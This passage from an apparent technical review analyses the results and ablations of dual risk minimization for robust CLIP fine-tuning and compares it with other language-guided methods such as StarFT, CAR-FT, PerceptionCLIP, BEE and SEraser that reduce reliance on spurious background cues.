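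Li and colleagues reused some baseline scores from earlier papers, and their FLYP scores for this model match those Goyal and colleagues had published. DRM and FLYP therefore probably ran under different conditions. On ImageNet, for instance, DRM used batches of 256 images and FLYP used batches of 512. Goyal and colleagues found that halving FLYP's batch size lowered its score under distribution shift by one point, so the smaller batches, if anything, put DRM at a disadvantage.

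### The headline figures

The paper's abstract reports higher scores, which rise from 75.9 to 77.1 on the ImageNet variants, from 47.1 to 51.8 on iWildCam and from 50.7 to 53.1 on FMoW. These are for ViT-L/14@336, the largest of the three CLIP models tested, which takes 336-by-336-pixel images. Both scores in each pair include WiSE-FT, so they compare FLYP plus weight averaging with DRM plus weight averaging. The relative gains are 1.6, 10.0 and 4.7 percent. They average over 5 percent, as the paper claims, but only the iWildCam gain is above 5 percent.

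The next table shows DRM's lead over FLYP under shift for each model, in points, first without and then with WiSE-FT.

| Model | ImageNet variants | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 3.0 / 0.8 | 4.4 / 4.3 | 4.6 / 4.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.1 / 1.1 | 7.3 / 7.7 | 3.1 / 2.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336 | 1.0 / 1.2 | 6.0 / 4.7 | 2.0 / 2.4 |

Dual risk minimization's lead shrinks as model size increases on ImageNet and FMoW when neither method uses WiSE-FT. On iWildCam, the lead is larger for both of the bigger models than for ViT-B/16.

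### Where the ImageNet gain comes from

The average over the five ImageNet variants hides large differences. These are the accuracies of ViT-B/16 on each:

| Test set | Zero-shot | FLYP | DRM | DRM's lead | Lead with WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 73.0 | 73.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 71.4 | 77.8 | +6.4 | +3.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 48.1 | 53.3 | +5.2 | +1.2 |
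| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 49.6 | 52.5 | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 58.7 | 58.6 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Almost four fifths of the gain comes from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where FLYP had fallen below the zero-shot model. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, DRM only returns to the zero-shot level. Preserving CLIP's existing abilities would be enough to explain that result, and soft labels from the original CLIP encourage this preservation.

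Weight averaging with WiSE-FT raises FLYP's accuracy on the five variants by 3.0 points but DRM's by only 0.8, which suggests that the benefits of weight averaging and DRM overlap. With WiSE-FT, FLYP reaches 63.2 percent on the variants, the same as DRM without it, and is 0.9 points more accurate on ImageNet itself. Someone who fine-tunes this model on ImageNet can therefore get most of DRM's benefit without concept descriptions.

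DRM produces no gain on ObjectNet, the ImageNet variant where relying less on backgrounds should help most, because its objects appear in unexpected rooms. But the objects also appear at odd angles, and a concept description doesn't obviously help a model recognize an upside-down chair. The result is evidence against a large reduction in background reliance on ImageNet, but it can't rule out a modest one.

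### New cameras, later years and new countries

On iWildCam and FMoW, WiSE-FT raises FLYP's OOD score by only 1.5 and 0.7 points, and almost all of DRM's lead remains. Zero-shot CLIP performs too poorly on these tasks for DRM's gain to come from preserving its predictions, so DRM must help the model learn something from the fine-tuning data that generalizes better out of distribution.

Part of the gain on iWildCam comes from better classification in general. With ViT-L/14, DRM raised macro F1 by 7.3 points on new cameras and by 5.8 on familiar ones, so the gap narrowed by only 1.5 points. Text descriptions may help most with species that have few training pictures, and that would raise both scores even if the model relied on the background as much as before.

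On FMoW, by contrast, worst-region accuracy rose by 4.6 points with ViT-B/16 and 3.1 points with ViT-L/14, while ID accuracy hardly changed with either, so general improvement does not explain the gain well. But Li and colleagues do not report average accuracy on the later images, so it is unclear whether DRM helps with later images from all regions or mainly with those from the region where FLYP did worst.

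The results for new countries, again with ViT-B/16, also favour DRM:

| Method | Dollar Street-DA, ID | Dollar Street-DA, OOD | GeoYFCC-DA, ID | GeoYFCC-DA, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 82.4 ± 0.3 | 71.8 ± 0.2 | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 58.0 ± 0.3 |
| FLYP with WiSE-FT | 82.4 ± 0.2 | 72.7 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 0.3 | 58.7 ± 0.2 |
| DRM | 81.4 ± 0.2 | 73.9 ± 0.3 | 71.8 ± 0.4 | 62.5 ± 0.4 |
| DRM with WiSE-FT | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 74.7 ± 0.2 | 71.8 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 0.2 |

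On Dollar Street-DA, the gap between training countries and new ones was 10.6 points with FLYP and 7.5 with DRM, partly because DRM scored a point lower than FLYP in the training countries. On GeoYFCC-DA, the gap fell from 13.0 to 9.3 points, still far above the zero-shot model's 3.9. In another country, both a stove and the kitchen around it may look different, so these gains could come from recognizing the object better, relying less on the surroundings, or both.

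### Taking the method apart

Li and colleagues changed one part of DRM at a time to find out which parts matter. All of these ablations use ViT-L/14 on iWildCam without WiSE-FT. The soft labels come from concept descriptions except where noted in the table.

| Training | Prediction from | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompts with ordinary labels (FLYP) | Default prompts | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| Descriptions with ordinary labels | Descriptions | 56.9 | 43.4 |
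| Descriptions with soft labels | Descriptions | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| Two losses, ordinary labels in both | Mixture | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| Two losses, soft labels from default prompts | Mixture | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| Two losses, soft labels without rescaling | Mixture | 32.1 | 24.2 |
| **DRM** | Mixture | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| DRM | Default prompts | 60.4 | 45.1 |
| DRM | Descriptions | 54.8 | 47.2 |
| Both losses on default prompts | Default prompts | 54.4 | 45.1 |
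| Both losses on descriptions | Descriptions | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Two separate models | Average of outputs | 59.7 | 45.7 |
| Two separate models | Average of weights | 57.5 | 44.7 |

The OOD gain of 7.3 points over FLYP comes in two steps. Adding a second loss on the concept descriptions raises the score from 41.9 to 45.1, even with ordinary labels. This version only gives the model a second text for each class and averages two predictions, without estimating how clearly a picture shows the core features. Switching to soft labels then adds 4.1 points, a little over half of the total gain.

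Soft labels can help a model simply by making it less overconfident, whatever they are based on. However, the version trained with soft labels from the default prompts scored 45.1 on new cameras, no better than with ordinary labels, and did worse on familiar ones. Softness alone therefore does not produce the gain, and the text behind the soft labels matters. This is the strongest support in the paper for concept descriptions, but the control is imperfect because soft labels from default prompts may also be more or less uncertain on average than DRM's. Shuffling DRM's soft labels among the pictures of each class would remove that difference. The labels would be just as soft, but they would no longer indicate which pictures show the animal clearly.

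Without rescaling, the score collapses to 24.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to affinities that are too high for some classes whatever the picture shows. But their rescaled labels also use the correct class, while the version without rescaling uses only the original CLIP's prediction. That prediction is often wrong on camera-trap pictures, so the second loss would frequently train the model toward the wrong species. The experiment shows that raw zero-shot predictions make bad targets here, but not how much of the improvement comes from rescaling and how much from using the correct class.

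### One prediction or two

The trained DRM model can also classify with only one of its two sets of texts. With default prompts alone, it scored 45.1 on new cameras, 3.2 points above FLYP, which uses the same kind of prompt. The second loss can affect this prediction only through the shared encoders, so it must have improved them. With descriptions alone, the model scored 47.2, and the mixture of the two added two points. On familiar cameras, the default prompts did much better than the descriptions, and the mixture again beat both.

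Dual risk minimization outperforms an ordinary ensemble. Li and colleagues trained one model on the default prompts with ordinary labels and another on the descriptions with soft labels, then averaged their outputs. This ensemble scored 45.7 on new cameras, slightly less than the second model alone. Training a single model on both losses together scored 3.5 points higher than the ensemble.

Using separate texts for the two losses also matters. When both losses used the same texts, the OOD score was 45.1 with default prompts and 46.0 with descriptions. The second loss alone scored about the same, 45.3 and 46.3, so adding the ordinary loss on the same texts brought no benefit under shift. This fits the argument that ordinary labels weaken the link between a description and the core features. The shared-text versions also predict from a single set of texts, so it is fairer to compare them with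 DRM's single predictions. DRM's default-prompt prediction has the same OOD score as the shared-text version with default prompts, and its description-based prediction is only 1.2 points above the one with descriptions. Most of DRM's advantage under shift appears when it combines its two predictions.

FLYP's contrastive loss contributes too. DRM scored 43.9 on new cameras with standard full fine-tuning instead of FLYP, and 46.3 with LP-FT. Li and colleagues do not give ViT-L/14 scores for those two methods without DRM, so it is unclear how much DRM itself adds to them.

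DRM also improved the score on new cameras for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet instead of captions. This model had two classification layers, one for the ordinary labels and one for soft labels from CLIP ViT-L/14. Here the soft labels came from a different and much larger model, so some of the improvement may reflect knowledge that the ResNet-50 lacked.

### The weight of the second loss

DRM is fairly insensitive to λ between 1 and 5. The table shows ViT-L/14 on iWildCam and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The second column is the weight of the default prompts in the mixture, which depends on λ.

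| λ | Default prompts | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | ImageNet, ID | ImageNet, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FLYP) | 1 | 56.0 | 41.9 | 82.6 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 59.1 | 47.3 | 81.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 81.8 | 63.1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 61.8 | 49.2 | 82.0 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 60.9 | 48.6 | 81.9 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 81.7 | 63.3 |

Setting λ = 1 already gives about three quarters of the OOD gain. Among the positive weights, λ = 3 gives the best ID score on both datasets. It also gives the best OOD score on iWildCam and is 0.2 points below the best on ImageNet. On these two datasets, then, a user without shifted test data loses little by choosing λ on ID data. Changing λ affects both the training loss and the mixture, so the table does not show which of the two needs the larger weight.

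On iWildCam, raising λ from 1 to 3 lowered training accuracy from 88.3 to 87.4 percent and raised validation accuracy from 81.6 to 82.4 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that DRM reduces overfitting. Reduced overfitting is also consistent with the large gain on familiar cameras, and it means some of the OOD gain may have little to do with core features.

### The choice of language model

Five language models wrote descriptions for iWildCam, and DRM beat FLYP with all of them:

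| Source of descriptions | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (FLYP) | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 53.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | 54.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3, 405 billion parameters | 53.9 | 40.5 |

The paper's caption labels these results as ViT-L/14, but the scores for FLYP and for DRM with GPT-4 are identical to the ViT-B/16 scores in the paper's main table. The caption is almost certainly wrong, since ViT-L/14 scored 41.9 and 49.2 on new cameras.

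The weaker language models made mistakes when describing animals. The smallest Llama-3 described the waterbuck, a shaggy brown antelope, as having a reddish-brown coat, and made a similar error about the white-lipped peccary. GPT-3.5 mentioned the "distinctive call" of the great tinamou, a bird, which a photograph cannot show. DRM still gained 3.6 points with the smallest Llama-3, compared with 4.4 points with GPT-4.

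That is convenient for users, who can run a small open model instead of paying for a large one. It also raises a question about why DRM works. If the gain depends on descriptions that pick out the core features, worse descriptions should reduce it noticeably. Perhaps most of the worse descriptions were still good enough to rank the pictures of each species, or perhaps much of the gain doesn't depend on accurate descriptions. Giving each species another species' description would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this test.

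### How far the ablations can be trusted

The ablations that separate the effects of the two losses, the soft labels and the mixture all use one model and one dataset, iWildCam. That is the benchmark where DRM gains most with ViT-L/14, and its macro F1 is a noisy score. The parts may matter in different proportions with other models or datasets. On ImageNet, preserving the original model's abilities probably accounts for more of the gain.

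The ablation tables give no confidence intervals. In the main results for the same model and dataset, the OOD intervals were ±0.7 points for FLYP and ±0.4 for DRM. The 4.1-point gain from soft labels is far larger than these, but differences of around a point are not reliable, such as the difference between the two sets of texts when both losses use the same set.

The score 45.1 also appears for four different versions of the method. Two of these, the one with soft labels from default prompts and the one with default prompts in both losses, share an ID score of 54.4 as well. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, and one of the affected numbers is from the control that best supports the use of concept descriptions.

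### Whether the model uses fewer shortcuts

Li and colleagues did not test their fine-tuned models on Waterbirds or on images with replaced backgrounds. They did remove objects and backgrounds from Hard ImageNet images, but they ran that experiment on the original CLIP, so it tests the quality of the descriptions rather than how a model behaves after DRM. The claim that DRM models rely more on core features is therefore inferred from higher scores on benchmarks where much besides the background changes.

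The inference is reasonable, since the choice of text for the soft labels made a clear difference on new cameras. But richer information about each species, less overfitting and averaging two predictions could produce the same scores. A direct test would be to paste animals from iWildCam onto empty frames from the same camera and from other cameras, then compare how much accuracy FLYP and DRM lose when the camera changes. Pasting onto the same camera's frames would control for any damage from the editing.

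Other researchers could run this test without training anything, because the code page of Li and colleagues links to fine-tuned iWildCam models. On new cameras, the ViT-B/16 model scores 40.5 and the ViT-L/14 model scores 48.8, close to the scores in the paper.

### Comparisons with other methods

Li and colleagues compared DRM with four other recent methods for fine-tuning CLIP, all with ViT-B/16. CLIPood, the only one not described so far, keeps a weighted average of the model's weights during training. The OOD scores without WiSE-FT were:

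| Method | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPood | 36.1 ± 0.4 | 40.8 ± 0.9 |
| TPGM | 35.9 ± 0.4 | 39.6 ± 0.8 |
| Lipsum-FT | 36.6 ± 0.7 | 41.3 ± 1.0 |
| CaRot | 34.3 ± 0.3 | 39.8 ± 0.6 |
| DRM | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 45.9 ± 1.1 |

DRM leads the best of these rivals by 3.4 points on iWildCam and 4.6 on FMoW. Researchers tend to know the right settings for their own method better than for others, which can inflate such a lead. Settings can matter a lot. For CaRot, Morelli and colleagues report only 29.2 and 26.8 on the same two tests, 5 and 13 points below Li and colleagues' results for it. So Li and colleagues seem to have given at least this rival a fair chance.

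A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent rerun of DRM, and no paper in which another group compares its own method with DRM. Such work may exist, but for now the evidence for DRM comes from the people who proposed it. Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and iWildCam and compared their method with eight others, including FLYP and Lipsum-FT but not DRM. Morelli and colleagues compared theirs with FLYP, WiSE-FT and *StarFT* (2025), among others. StarFT also uses text to discourage spurious cues.

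Scores from separate papers can only give a rough ranking, because FLYP's scores vary between them. On familiar iWildCam cameras, Oh and colleagues give FLYP 50.1 and their own method 51.3, while Li and colleagues give FLYP 52.2 and DRM 54.1. For ViT-L/14 on FMoW, *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists FLYP's worst-region accuracy as 46.0 percent, while the DRM paper lists it as 48.2. A two-point difference between papers may therefore mean nothing. Yuan and colleagues report plain accuracy on iWildCam and FMoW instead of macro F1 and worst-region accuracy, so their results on those datasets cannot be ranked against DRM's.

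Two later methods can be compared with DRM because Suzuki and colleagues tested DiVE, and Morelli and colleagues tested SAE-FT, with the same model, data and metrics. The ImageNet variants here are V2, R, A and Sketch, and none of the rows includes WiSE-FT.

| Method | ImageNet | Four variants | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
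| DRM | 82.0 | 64.3 | 40.0 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 64.7 | 37.2 | | |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

On ImageNet, DRM matches the two later methods under distribution shift and is slightly behind them in-distribution (ID), even though neither uses class descriptions. On iWildCam, DRM leads them by 1.9 and 2.8 points, which is about as much as results vary between papers. Its 3.1-point lead over SAE-FT in the worst FMoW region is more substantial, and the two methods have nearly the same ID accuracy on that dataset. The case for DRM over these alternatives is therefore strongest on specialised tasks where zero-shot CLIP does poorly.

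## Other methods that use language to reduce reliance on spurious cues

Dual risk minimization (DRM) uses language to describe the features that define a class. Other methods use it to name cues a model should not rely on, or to tell the model about the setting of a picture. Some change the training loss, while others change the prompts or embeddings and keep CLIP's weights fixed.

### StarFT

A weakness of FLYP motivates naming spurious cues. *StarFT* fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with FLYP, then tested it on Waterbirds without training on any Waterbirds images. Average accuracy barely changed, from 87.1 to 87.2 percent, but accuracy fell on both minority groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land), from 25.9 to 21.5 percent on the worst group. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs had apparently made the model rely more on backgrounds.

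StarFT (spurious textual alignment regularization) adds a penalty to FLYP that works as follows.

1. Ask GPT-3.5 which spurious correlations are possible when classifying natural images. The answers include background, texture and resolution.
2. Ask for keywords of one kind, and turn them into phrases such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach".
3. In each training batch, attach a randomly chosen phrase to each class prompt, which gives texts such as "a photo of a [class] in the mountains".
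4. Penalise the fine-tuned model if its response to these texts differs from the original model's.

The main experiments use only background phrases, and the same list serves every dataset.

Let $u_j$ be the extended text for example $j$ in the batch, and $y_j$ its class. For image $x_i$, the method turns the affinities with the texts of all *other* classes into probabilities:

$$q_\theta(j\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{A_\theta(x_i,u_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_i}e^{A_\theta(x_i,u_k)/\tau}},\qquad y_j\ne y_i .$$

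This is a masked softmax, because it leaves out the texts of the image's own class. With $q_0$ for the same probabilities from the original model, the training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{FLYP}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_0(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\big).$$

The penalty is zero when the two models agree. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.1 on other datasets, and shrinks linearly during training so that the model can fit the labels more freely later.

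The mask matters when the original model is weak. On camera-trap pictures, zero-shot CLIP is often confident about the wrong species, and training the fine-tuned model to copy its low confidence in the right one would conflict with the labels. Without the mask, StarFT's score on new iWildCam cameras fell from 37.1 to 35.0.

Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a ladder on snow, the only texts of other classes are "skis in the snow" and "a surfboard on the beach", and the original model gives these texts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If fine-tuning raised the probability of the skis text to 0.9, the divergence would be 0.04. If the probability fell to 0.5 because the model no longer used the snow, the divergence would be 0.19. The penalty therefore discourages weakening the link between snow and skis as well as strengthening it. StarFT can stop a cue from growing, but its penalty does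 not encourage the model to drop a cue that CLIP already had.

The next table compares StarFT with other methods, all with ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The four variants are V2, R, A and Sketch.

| Method | ImageNet | Four variants | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 25.9 | 87.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 27.1 | 85.6 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 21.5 | 87.2 |
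| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.4 | 27.1 | 89.5 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 40.2 | 90.1 |

On Waterbirds, StarFT's published worst-group accuracy is 14.30 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's, and its average accuracy is 3.02 points higher. Its worst-group accuracy is 18.7 points higher than FLYP's.

StarFT's large improvement over the original model is odd, since its penalty only holds the model to the original's responses. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, may make the model better at recognising birds but also strengthen the influence of backgrounds. With FLYP, the influence of backgrounds would outweigh the better recognition in the minority groups, while StarFT would limit that influence and keep the better recognition.

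On ImageNet itself, the choice of phrases turned out to matter little. *StarFT* built the method up from FLYP one part at a time:

| Texts used in the penalty | ImageNet | Four variants |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (FLYP) | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| Class prompts with nothing added | 80.4 | 63.2 |
| Class prompts with random words | 82.3 | 63.8 |
| Class prompts with background phrases | 82.7 | 64.2 |
| The same, with the mask | 82.3 | 64.6 |
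| The same, with the mask and decaying weight | 82.9 | 64.4 |

Random words alone give 3.2 of the 3.8 points that StarFT gains on the variants, and background phrases add 0.4. Phrases about texture and phrases about resolution each reach 64.7 percent, at least as good as phrases about backgrounds. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping the model's outputs close to the original's, as Lipsum-FT does with random texts. The phrases could matter more on Waterbirds, where the background is the known spurious cue, but the paper does not repeat the comparison there.

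### CAR-FT

An older method, *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (CAR-FT, 2022), also preserves the original model's responses to context, but for a different reason. It is based on the idea that CLIP can distinguish kinds of pictures and that ordinary fine-tuning damages this ability.

CAR-FT compares each image with texts that describe contexts, such as "a sketch of a", averaging each text's embedding over the class names. The affinities give a probability for each context. If $p_{\text{ctx}}(x;\theta_0)$ is this distribution for the original image encoder and $p_{\text{ctx}}(x;\theta)$ the one for the encoder during fine-tuning, the method adds

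$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ctx}}(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ctx}}(x;\theta)\big)$$

to the ordinary classification loss. The context texts stay the same, so only the image encoder can change the result.

CAR-FT's preservation of a model's ability to recognise snow is compatible with making it robust to snow, because a model can represent the setting without using it to choose the class. Recognising that a picture is a sketch could also help the model classify sketches. But CAR-FT controls only what the encoder represents, so the classification layer can still give snow a large weight for *skis* if that lowers the training loss.

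In the comparison in *StarFT*, CAR-FT helped with changes of style but not with a misleading background, which fits this description. It scored 62.5 percent on the four ImageNet variants, almost 2 points more than FLYP, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 24.8 percent, about a point below zero-shot CLIP.

### Naming what to keep or what not to learn

DRM needs a language model that can describe what each class, such as a waterbuck, looks like, while StarFT only needs one that can list the kinds of background found in photographs. StarFT's task is much easier, and the same list can be used for a thousand classes. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the newer Llama-3.3 changed StarFT's score on the ImageNet variants by only 0.1 points.

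StarFT's list of phrases can never be complete, because the core features of a class fit into a sentence but the number of things that might accompany it has no limit. In camera-trap pictures, the cue could be a particular tree stump or the colour of the infrared flash. Neither is on the list, so the penalty does little to stop the model from learning them. Some phrases also make no sense for a task, such as "under a blue sky" and "during sunset" for satellite images.

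This may be why StarFT gains so little on specialised tasks. It scored 0.5 points higher than FLYP in the same paper on new iWildCam cameras and 0.9 points higher in the worst FMoW region. DRM's gains over FLYP with the same model were 4.4 and 4.6 points. On the four ImageNet variants, DRM and StarFT scored nearly the same, at 64.3 and 64.4 percent. StarFT's smaller penalty weight on the specialised tasks and DRM's averaging of two predictions could also explain the difference in gains.

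The methods fail in different ways when the language model generates the wrong features. In DRM, a wrong description produces a wrong training target. For example, a description that gives the waterbuck a reddish coat can lower the soft labels of clear pictures, and one that mentions a river can make the fine-tuned model rely on water.

The corresponding mistake in StarFT is to list a core feature as spurious. One of its texture phrases, "with prickly features", is a fair description of a porcupine, so the penalty would hold the model to CLIP's original response to prickliness. The mask limits the damage by constraining only the image's relation to the texts of other classes, so a picture of a porcupine can still move closer to its own class text. *StarFT* similarly argues that the model can still learn from everything the phrases do not mention. Restricting too much did reduce performance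 slightly, as using all three lists of phrases together lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.9 to 82.4 percent.

A mistake in StarFT's list is therefore usually just a missed opportunity to help the model, while a mistake in a concept description can harm it. But StarFT helps less when the texts are right, because it cannot direct the model toward the features it should use.

### Detecting cues from gaps in accuracy

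In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) look for spurious cues in the fine-tuning data before they try to weaken them. These can include cues that a general list of backgrounds would omit, such as a baby as a cue for a pacifier.

They run an object detector on the training pictures to find which other objects appear in them. For each class and each object $s$, they compute

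$$\delta(s)=\text{accuracy with } s \text{ in the picture}-\text{accuracy without } s,$$

and rank the objects by this difference. For a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the largest gap they list is for *baby pacifier*. The model was far more accurate when a baby was in the picture, by 62.1 points according to the paper's table and about 69 according to its text. Without the baby, it tended to answer *water bottle*. For *can opener*, the presence of a can made a difference of 45.2 points.

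A large gap does not prove that the cue is spurious. Taxis that are not yellow may be harder to recognise, but many people would consider the colour part of what makes a taxi recognisable. Pictures with and without a baby may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the pacifier. Yang and colleagues therefore have a person judge each detected cue. This takes much less work than labelling every picture, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

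The fine-tuning step uses CLIP's contrastive loss plus terms that arrange the embeddings into groups. For image $x_i$ and another image $x_p$ from the same group, such a term has the form

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x_i)^\top f(x_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{f(x_i)^\top f(x_k)/\tau}},$$

where $k$ runs over the images in the batch. It pulls members of a group together and pushes them away from everything else. Some terms group the examples by class. Another uses the cue, so that waterbirds on water move away from waterbirds on land and from landbirds. The aim is to stop the embedding from treating "waterbird" and "water" as the same thing. The cue term can work on images, which requires a cue label for each image, or on texts, which does not. Both encoders stay frozen, and training changes only the final linear maps into the shared embedding space.

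Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two CLIP models on Waterbirds itself. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14@336 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 44.9 | 34.0 |
| Empirical risk minimization | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| GroupDRO | 73.7 | 90.8 |
| CLIP's contrastive loss alone | 77.1 | 89.7 |
| With the cue term on texts | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| With the cue term on images | 77.5 | 90.5 |

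The improvement over ordinary training is large, but nearly all of it comes from CLIP's contrastive loss, and the added terms contribute less than a point. Yang and colleagues put more emphasis on heat maps, which they score by how well the evidence for the correct class overlaps with the bird. For ResNet-50 on landbirds over water, this score was 0.13 with the contrastive loss alone and 0.59 with the cue term on images. However, the original model already scored 0.48, and for the larger model the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.71.

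All the trained models in the table also benefited from group labels, because Yang and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. A user without group labels could not do this. This stopping rule may also help explain why contrastive fine-tuning did so well here, while FLYP on ImageNet harmed the minority groups, although the two experiments differ in many other ways, including which weights they update.

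### Putting the context into the prompt

The remaining methods keep CLIP's encoders as they are. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, have CLIP work out the context of a picture first and then choose the class given that context. If $z$ is a possible context, such as *on land* or *on water*, the final prediction is

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_z \hat p(y\mid x,z)\,\hat p(z\mid x).$$

The method estimates $\hat p(y\mid x,z)$ by comparing the picture with texts that all mention the same context, such as "a photo of a landbird, on water" and "a photo of a waterbird, on water". It estimates $\hat p(z\mid x)$ by comparing the picture with texts that describe the contexts. Because CLIP sometimes misjudges the context, the method uses a temperature above 1 to make this second estimate less confident.

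Naming the setting in the class texts can help because a setting affects the prediction only when it is closer to one class text than to the other. With default prompts, snow favours *skis* over *ladder*. If both texts mention snow, both are close to snowy pictures, so more of the snow's effect on the prediction cancels out.

An and colleagues tested whether the context information itself helps. They altered ImageNet photographs in 13 ways, for example by turning them upside down or adding fog, and named the alteration in the prompt. Naming the correct alteration raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, compared with 0.57 for naming a wrong one and 0.64 for adding random characters. About half of the benefit comes from something other than the correct context, perhaps because longer texts resemble real captions more closely.

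On Waterbirds, the results depended heavily on which contexts An and colleagues listed. With only *on land* and *on water*, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.3 to 66.1 percent for ViT-B/32 but fell from 26.8 to 16.1 percent for ViT-B/16. A longer list that also included places such as forests improved all four models they tried. For ViT-B/16, the longer list brought worst-group accuracy to 41.1 percent, while average accuracy fell from 87.3 to 85.8 percent. They name sensitivity to wording as a limitation of their method. The method needs no group labels, but someone must choose the background as the relevant context in advance.

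Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, remove the need to make that decision. Their method, BEE, finds the cues by looking at what a classifier has learned:

1. Write captions for the training pictures with a captioning model and extract keywords from them.
2. Use a language model and a dictionary of related words to remove keywords that name or describe a class.
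3. Train a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, starting from the text embeddings of the class names.
4. For each class, look for remaining keywords whose text embeddings lie much closer to that class's trained weights than to those of some other class.

The score of keyword $b$ for class $k$ is $w_k^\top g(b)-\min_{j} w_j^\top g(b)$, where $w_k$ are the trained weights. On Waterbirds, BEE finds *forest*, *bamboo* and *grass* for landbirds, and *lake*, *boat* and *lifeguard* for waterbirds. Because BEE examines the weights rather than the errors, it can find a cue even if no training or validation picture exposes it, but it needs labelled training pictures for the task.

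On ImageNet, it found that *firemen* count as evidence for *fire truck*. To test this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked that the pictures followed the instructions. A CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet recognised every peafowl in the first set. In the second, it recognised only 5.3 percent and labelled 93.4 percent of the pictures *fire truck*, though none showed one. The accuracy of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without CLIP fell from 100 to 55.9 percent on the same pictures, so part of the problem probably comes from ImageNet.

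BEE uses the cues by writing a prompt for every combination of class and cue, such as "a photo of a landbird in the forest" and "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and scoring each class by its best-matching prompt. With ViT-L/14, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 35.2 to 50.3 percent and average accuracy from 84.2 to 86.3 percent. Cues found by three earlier methods, used the same way, gave worst-group accuracies between 46.1 and 48.1 percent, so most of the improvement comes from putting backgrounds in the prompts and only a little from BEE's choice of backgrounds.

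BEE's cues were more useful in an experiment on training without counterexamples. Păduraru and colleagues removed all landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the training set, then trained a linear classifier with a penalty for each cue $b$ proportional to

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(w_k^\top g(b)-\bar a_b\big)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar a_b$ is the average of $w_k^\top g(b)$ over them. The penalty is zero when all classes are equally close to the cue, in which case the cue contributes nothing to the choice between them. Worst-group accuracy was 57.9 percent, compared with 43.2 for ordinary training, 38.9 for GroupDRO and 46.6 with randomly chosen keywords in the penalty. GroupDRO had nothing to work with because the minority groups were gone. Here the content of the text clearly mattered, which the ImageNet experiments with StarFT failed to show.

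### Erasing the background's contribution

SEraser, the method in *Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), shows the model the background instead of naming it. It adjusts the prompt separately for each test picture, replacing the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors and keeping the class name fixed.

For each picture $x$, a segmentation model marks the object, and the rest becomes an auxiliary picture $x_{\text{bg}}$. SEraser then changes the prompt vectors to lower

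$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid x_{\text{bg}})\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

so that the background alone no longer favours any class. Finally, it classifies the whole picture with the adjusted prompt. The loss also includes a term that keeps predictions confident on the parts that are not to be erased, since otherwise the model could lower the divergence by becoming unsure about everything.

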